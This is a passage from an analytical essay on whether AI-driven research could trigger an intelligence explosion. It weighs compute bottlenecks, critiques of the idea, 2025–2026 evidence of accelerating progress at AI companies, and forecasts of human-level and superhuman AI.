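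Good data may also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. A Forethought newsletter answers that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data, so a forecast that extends the software trend doesn't need an ever-growing supply of data. This answer assumes that past software progress came from using data more efficiently, while Millidge claims that much of it came from better data.

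### Can thinking replace experiments?

The sharpest argument has been over computing power for experiments, because a software intelligence explosion by definition uses only the computers available at its start. Economists would ask for the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, written σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of computers limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

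In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, the requirement is stricter. When computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r has to exceed 3, which matches the factor of three by which Ho and Whitfill lowered their estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

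Epoch AI, the first sceptics to put a number on σ, used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson, who expects computing to matter less, reconstructed their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with a standard formula that gives thinking and computing equal weight. The table uses that formula to show how many times faster than today software would improve if thinking increased while the number of computers stayed the same.

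| σ | 1,000 times the thinking | 100,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The top row is the project in which AI speeds up only half of the work. Davidson says that estimates of σ for the wider economy imply top speeds between 2 and 100 times today's. At 20 times today's speed, a year's progress would still take only about 18 days at first. Progress would then slow, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort could no longer grow to compensate.

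Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the number of workers per machine varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times.

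Davidson also thinks the low top speeds are implausible in themselves. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every piece of software the company uses. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options, so he would be surprised by a top speed below ten. This is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low top speed.

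Davidson's best argument is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the number of experiments isn't fixed even if the number of computers is. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and better software doesn't add any of those because the largest runs grow with it. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, since training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which nothing can replace large experiments. It doesn't rule out a milder one that companies have so far overcome by hiring many more people.

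He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so limited computing power would probably not hold up the early stages of an intelligence explosion but might well stop the later ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had assumed a value of 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. A much smaller increase would still be a fast takeoff by most definitions.

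Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ inside AI companies instead of borrowing it. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies that could easily replace researchers with computing would respond by buying far more computing per employee, and these companies did. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a shortage of computers wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

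They then counted experiments of nearly the largest size instead of raw computing power. Training runs had grown so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing got cheaper. Companies kept paying for them, as expected if researchers can't replace them. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

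The data are too weak to show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of large experiments never changed, and such data can't show what happens when it does. The ratio may also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments and related work as for final training runs in 2024.

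There are also reasons to doubt the estimate of 2.58. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in a different way, σ fell to 0.89, which is below 1, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right thing to count, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both wrote with Cunningham a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

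### How strong is the feedback loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues found a way to test for runaway progress without knowing σ. They ask how much faster research goes when AI becomes a little more capable, which a company could in principle measure directly. The measurement would include the effect of any bottleneck that already holds research back. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even with the same number of people and computers. This is less dramatic than an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI's abilities becoming infinite in a finite time.

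They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1 and doubling efficiency takes twice the effort. For AI to keep up the pace by itself, then, each extra 4.5 points must double research effort. That is roughly 15% more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, are one point apart.

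The figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made research four times as productive over that period, which is probably too high. Even then, each point would have added only about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. The shortfall may be larger, because helping engineers with their tasks doesn't speed up the experiments they are waiting for.

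However, a different estimate of software progress would reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues took theirs from a 2024 study of basic training, but they also list a newer estimate, covering every stage of building a model, that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, that estimate doubles r and cuts the threshold to about 7% a point, which is below the 9% figure. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. They add that the effect of each point is probably rising, in which case an average since early 2025 understates it. Their calculation therefore gives some reason to doubt that progress was feeding on itself by mid-2026, but very little reason to think it won't later.

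They also describe how AI could produce a burst of progress that dies away. Suppose training requires two separate processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, the other will still need as much as before. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most with tasks where it can check results using little computing power, such as making models run faster, and less with inventing new model designs, where a proper check takes much more.

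### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, tools, other people and a culture as well as a brain. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and said a gifted child raised in the jungle would grow up as "a hairless ape". He therefore compared improving an AI's software to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and leaving everything else alone. He added that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world, and that civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years with steady rather than explosive results.

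In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves but doesn't expect an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it must need a lot. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with no record of human games and surpassed everything people knew about Go after three days of playing against itself. He also thinks that comparing people tells us little, because human brains all have nearly the same design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that humans couldn't.

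AlphaGo Zero's success is weaker evidence against Chollet than Yudkowsky suggests. A Go player's environment consists of a board, an opponent and a rule for deciding who won, and a computer can simulate all of these perfectly and very quickly. Progress can be extremely fast in any field that can be simulated this way. AI research partly fits this description, since researchers can test a model entirely on a computer, but each test takes far longer than a game of Go.

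Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would slow progress somewhat, but disputed Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers might speed progress up by a factor of 50. He thought that ordinary researchers with computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up by a factor of five at most. If research time is simply divided between thinking and waiting for computers, a fivefold gain from faster computers implies that about 80% of the time is spent waiting, so faster thinking could speed progress up by a factor of only 1.25. Both of his figures could be right only if fast thinkers learnt to make do with smaller experiments. He says that they would, but Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish this.

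In their 2011 MIT Technology Review article "The Singularity Isn't Near" (reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a different reason for slow progress, which they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further, so each advance takes longer. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they applied this to AI by arguing that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science.

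Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was playing on, and had cited only a 2001 essay. That essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had already argued that forecasters underestimate technology because they expect it to advance at its present pace, when the pace itself keeps increasing. In a part of his 2005 book reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil answers the point about the brain's complexity by arguing that the human genome contains a fairly small amount of design information, so the basic plan of the brain can't be as complicated as the finished organ looks.

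Neither Allen nor Kurzweil foresaw that engineers would get their software by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. This method comes closest to Allen's third route, and it didn't require a detailed understanding of the brain. Most of Allen's case for AI arriving late is therefore much weaker now, and Kurzweil's point about the genome has turned out to matter little. The complexity brake still applies to research in general. It is much the same idea as Bloom's finding that ideas get harder to find, and it again raises the question of whether AI can supply the extra research effort.

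### Software, science and the economy

AI software has few delays, because every step can happen inside a computer. Mathematics has fewer still, since a program can check a proof without anybody training a model or building a machine. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve very quickly at writing software, playing games and proving theorems, where results are easy to verify, and much more slowly at messier work. The main limit on AI research is the computing power needed for experiments, and σ determines how tight that limit is.

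In *Thinkism* (2008), published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly set out why laboratory science is slower. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He imagined people recognising an AI smarter than any human on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything written about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Cells grow at their own speed, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

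Kelly (2017) also addressed the idea that an AI could simulate the experiments. A simulation can run faster than the real system only by leaving something out, so someone has to check it against the real system, at that system's speed. A complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.

Kelly is right about the next day, and probably about the next year in medicine. But his argument applies only to how fast a single experiment can go, not to how many scientists run at once or how well they choose them. A thousand drug trials in parallel take no longer than one. If an AI needed three rounds of trials where people would have needed ten, medicine would move about three times faster, even though cells grew no more quickly. An AI can also learn more from old experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to save biologists a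 lot of laboratory work, but it learnt to do so from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

Kelly applied the same argument to AI research, where it is weaker. He wrote that inventing new kinds of mind takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as intelligence. That is true, but AI experiments don't need cells or colliders, and many take hours. His 2017 essay also called superhuman AI a myth. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton's CITP Blog, argues that this claim is unconvincing. The case against thinkism doesn't depend on it, since in 2008 Kelly thought it very possible that a smarter-than-human AI would arrive by 2045 and still expected no sudden change.

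The economy is likely to move slowest, because it needs factories, buildings, training and permission as well as discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Those expectations could prove far too low, but weak links would produce this kind of gap between expected productivity gains and progress in mathematics.

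Institutions can also slow AI companies directly. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and has ended projects worth $85 billion over three years. If officials delay the release of new models, companies earn less and can spend less on computers. These delays matter a great deal if better AI needs more chips every year, because progress would then depend on the speed of construction, finance and politics. A software explosion that could run on the chips a company already owns would escape nearly all of them.

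## What has happened since machines began to pass?

Jones and Bergen first reported in March 2025 that GPT-4.5 had passed a three-party Turing test. About twenty months have gone by since then without an intelligence explosion. That refutes the version of the argument that Warwick and Shah constructed in order to attack, in which the singularity follows a pass "in the blink of an eye". It is no evidence against Kurzweil, who allows sixteen years between a pass and the singularity, and only weak evidence against Good or Shanahan, whose scenarios start from a machine much more capable than GPT-4.5.

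GPT-4.5 was not the most capable model of its time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, it scores 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.5, and o3, released in April 2025, scores 149. Both are "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to reasoning models and other training that follows the main run. OpenAI meanwhile withdrew GPT-4.5, so the model that was best at seeming human led to little further progress.

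Fluent conversation had arrived earlier still. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, credits it to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. People could chat happily with GPT-3.5, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites METR's estimate that it could complete software tasks that take a human programmer only about 30 seconds. The evidence on whether AI progress has sped up since then comes from benchmarks, coding and research, and none of it measures conversation.

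### Did progress speed up?

Progress on general benchmarks was quick but steady in the first year after machines began to pass. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI scored the leading model at 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and 158.6 in early March 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.5 points a year on the company's own version.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend. The size of the acceleration depends on where the analyst breaks the trend line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that a break at an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, raises the rate to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. A different break gives 4.28 times the old rate. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because one model determines most of the new slope.

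Growth in METR's time horizons seems to have sped up sooner. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the doubling time for recent models fell from about seven months to about three and a half, or roughly tenfold growth a year. But the newest measurements are the least reliable. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The margin was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left too few that it might fail.

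Epoch AI checked four measures of AI progress for an acceleration, and three of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, fits a single straight line. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration reflects what companies chose to train for, and a benchmark average would overstate how much faster general ability is growing.

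Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do, because real work is messier than a benchmark task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies, where the tasks that AI completes are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, he reports, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. It also grew more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI research soon accelerates sharply. Four months is a short period, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company with the best evidence of acceleration, because it has not released its data in the same detail.

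The most dramatic evidence comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is a model's average error on text it has not seen. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and a recent model reached 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model among about 2.1.

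In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase that OpenAI had held back from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The standard formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run predict a slowdown.

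Seven times as fast a fall in loss does not mean seven times as fast progress in AI. The old rate was low partly because OpenAI was improving its models by other means, as these figures show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but only the third-highest score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He says loss is good at forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect the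 reinforcement learning that follows. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

The sudden bend in 2026 might also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the sample of held-back code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This makes losses before and after the change hard to compare, but it can't have caused the bend, which came nearly two years later. Microsoft has since measured its own model, MAI-2, on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company reaching such a low figure makes an artefact somewhat less likely, and Mowshowitz doubts there is one.

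### Is AI responsible for the speed-up?

A faster pace doesn't show that AI is improving itself, since companies have also been hiring, buying chips and changing their methods. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote to Pachocki's post attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss curve mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The company adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

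The closest look at the question comes from Anthropic, which gave METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data between August and October 2026. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen key employees. They published their conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

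By METR's measurement, scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

That last judgement rests partly on ruling out other explanations. METR was confident that training runs had not started growing faster, which agrees with Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But METR conceded that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the share due to AI is less certain than the acceleration itself. Employees also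 said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with few contributions from AI working alone, so the feedback loop METR describes still involves people.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of particular bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, called the details commercially sensitive and thought they would help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump, with Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased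 internal models make that hard to believe, but nobody outside can test them.

METR found no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. If correct, this finding is the best reply so far to the argument that a shortage of computers for experiments will soon hold research back. METR was not sure of it, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. All the scores also come from well-specified tasks, where the gains from AI should be largest.

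Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Google's evidence is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

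In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was behind the faster pace of Gemini releases and the gains in performance. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* explains that he meant AI systems help to develop later AI models under human oversight. This is much weaker than a machine rewriting itself. DeepMind released three more models between October and November, so it may have changed a good deal in that time, but the reports of the interview contain no measurements, and the October figures carry more weight for now. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, also reports that Google's parent company expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, which is another possible reason for the rapid releases.

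The two companies may differ, or the difference may be only in their indexes. Either way, a company's rate of progress does not necessarily double when AI writes most of its code.

Part of the gain may also come from better data, which algorithms alone don't supply. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of each year's best public model design and text collection, then compared their scores on fairly easy questions. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This supports Millidge's view that much of what people call progress in algorithms is progress in data. However, the experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ calculations, about a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ Kaplan mentions, and covered only methods published through 2025.

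### How much faster do researchers work?

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers were sometimes allowed to use AI tools and sometimes not. Their tasks took 19% longer with the tools, though the developers believed AI was making them faster (METR, 2025). METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

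METR describes the 19% slowdown as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one particular setting. By February 2026 it had newer data on how AI accelerates developers (METR, 2026), so the 19% figure is not a reliable description of current systems. The study's finding that people misjudge their own speed, even on work they have just done, has held up better.

The most striking figures are hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system.

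METR had criticised this sort of evidence before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which is roughly what METR found in the autumn.

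An accurate answer of "12 times" can be consistent with a company-wide pace that has only doubled. If researchers do 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the remaining 45%, which would include waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. The two figures also measure different things. AI makes it easy to produce a chart or a small program that nobody would have bothered with otherwise, so a person may work much faster without producing much more of value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the problem of low-value work, and METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its survey of AI users in May, while warning that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

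Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July note, METR (2026) used a standard economic model to work out what that implies about the researchers, which depends on how much faster coding has become and on how valuable extra code is. If coding had become very cheap and more code were very useful, output would have risen by more than eight times. If neither were true, it would have risen by less. That leaves two possibilities:

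- Coding has become at least 23 times as fast, but extra code is of limited use, because people soon run into other work that has not sped up.
- Coding has sped up much less, but extra code is valuable enough for researchers to spend more of their time on it.

Thomas Kwa concludes in the note that coding agents alone plausibly speed up individual Anthropic researchers more than twofold in either case. This assumes that the extra code is about as good as the old code. As a reason for caution, METR's *Notes* cite its March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a standard benchmark. But Anthropic counted merged code, which had at least passed whatever review the company requires.

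Choosing experiments is thought to be a harder part of research than writing code, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests it. The study gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant so that programming skill would not affect the result. The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of the 24 human experts recruited for the study. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as those attempts, and efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

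The result bears directly on whether thinking can replace experiments. A researcher who learns as much with less than half the computing power has in effect more than doubled the number of computers, which is what Davidson and Yudkowsky expected of very good researchers. Nobody could detect this skill by chatting with the model. But there were only eight tasks, and a person had to define each one. The tasks also did not test whether the model would choose a worthwhile problem, or whether its advantage would hold in experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu treated experiments of that size as irreplaceable in their sceptical estimate.

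### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Forecasters now mostly describe their milestone by the work a machine can do. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human would pass that test, so it is far stricter than the definition Chen and colleagues used. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years.

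His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, which he calls "Minimal AGI". According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), he is confident that the chance of reaching it before 2028 is over 50%, and provisionally estimates it at 65%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047.

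Much of the twenty-year difference comes from the wording. Under "every occupation", a single profession that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades, like one of Jones's weak links, while a minimal standard can be met without it. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's proofs in mathematics. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI.

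Forecasts about AI research itself fall in between. In February 2026 Kwa's simple model predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. OpenAI is aiming for a model that can make progress on deep learning by March 2028. In the discussion of METR's report that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd had been more doubtful in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), he looked for signs of an acceleration in AI companies' revenue and their researchers' productivity, and thought the productivity gains were probably too small to explain Mythos.

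Forecasters have had to adjust. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. One surprise in this direction is a reason to widen the range of a forecast, but hardly a reason to trust a straight extrapolation over the next year.

### From human level to superintelligence

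People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive may still disagree by more than a decade about how soon the next milestone will follow. The forecasts below estimate the time between different pairs of milestones, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | a strict Turing pass in 2029 | singularity in 2045 | 16 years |
| Tadepalli's central figures | AI research that speeds itself up | progress ten times as fast | about 15 years |
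| DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* | 1,000 human-level AIs | 100 million of them | 5 years |
| Chan and colleagues' illustration | AI that does all AI research | progress ten times as fast | about 17 months |
| Davidson | AI that can do every task people do | significantly superhuman AI | within a year |

*From AGI to ASI* is a 57-page report from June 2026 whose authors include Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate. It argues that superintelligence could arrive without self-improvement. As 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) explains, even if models never became cleverer than people, growth in computing would let a company run more and more copies of them. A thousand copies that multiply tenfold each year become 100 million in five years. DeepMind's researchers think 100 million human-level AIs that share what they learn and think a hundred times as fast as people would already be a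 superintelligence, which by their standard can do roughly what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years.

Tenfold growth a year is a reasonable assumption. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and if software efficiency keeps tripling, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, the two together would support about ten times as many copies each year. The starting number may be too low. Chan and colleagues thought one company could already run the equivalent of two million researchers, which at the same growth rate would reach 100 million in under two years. The argument's weak points are the delays in running experiments and Vinge's doubt that running a dog's mind faster would produce human insight, since more copies would not resolve either.

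The record since 2025 helps a little in choosing between a smooth takeoff and an abrupt one. If METR is right, research at Anthropic sped up while AI was still only assisting researchers, well before it could replace them. Christiano predicted that pattern, and Davidson's simulation reproduces it. Christiano also expected the economy to transform before superintelligence arrived. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so a test based on growth would not yet have detected a takeoff.

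Pachocki's account of mathematics fits Yudkowsky's view better. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single message thread. The loss had been falling all along, but the useful results came suddenly. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change in the same way as soon as 2027. He expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, a company starting from 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months.
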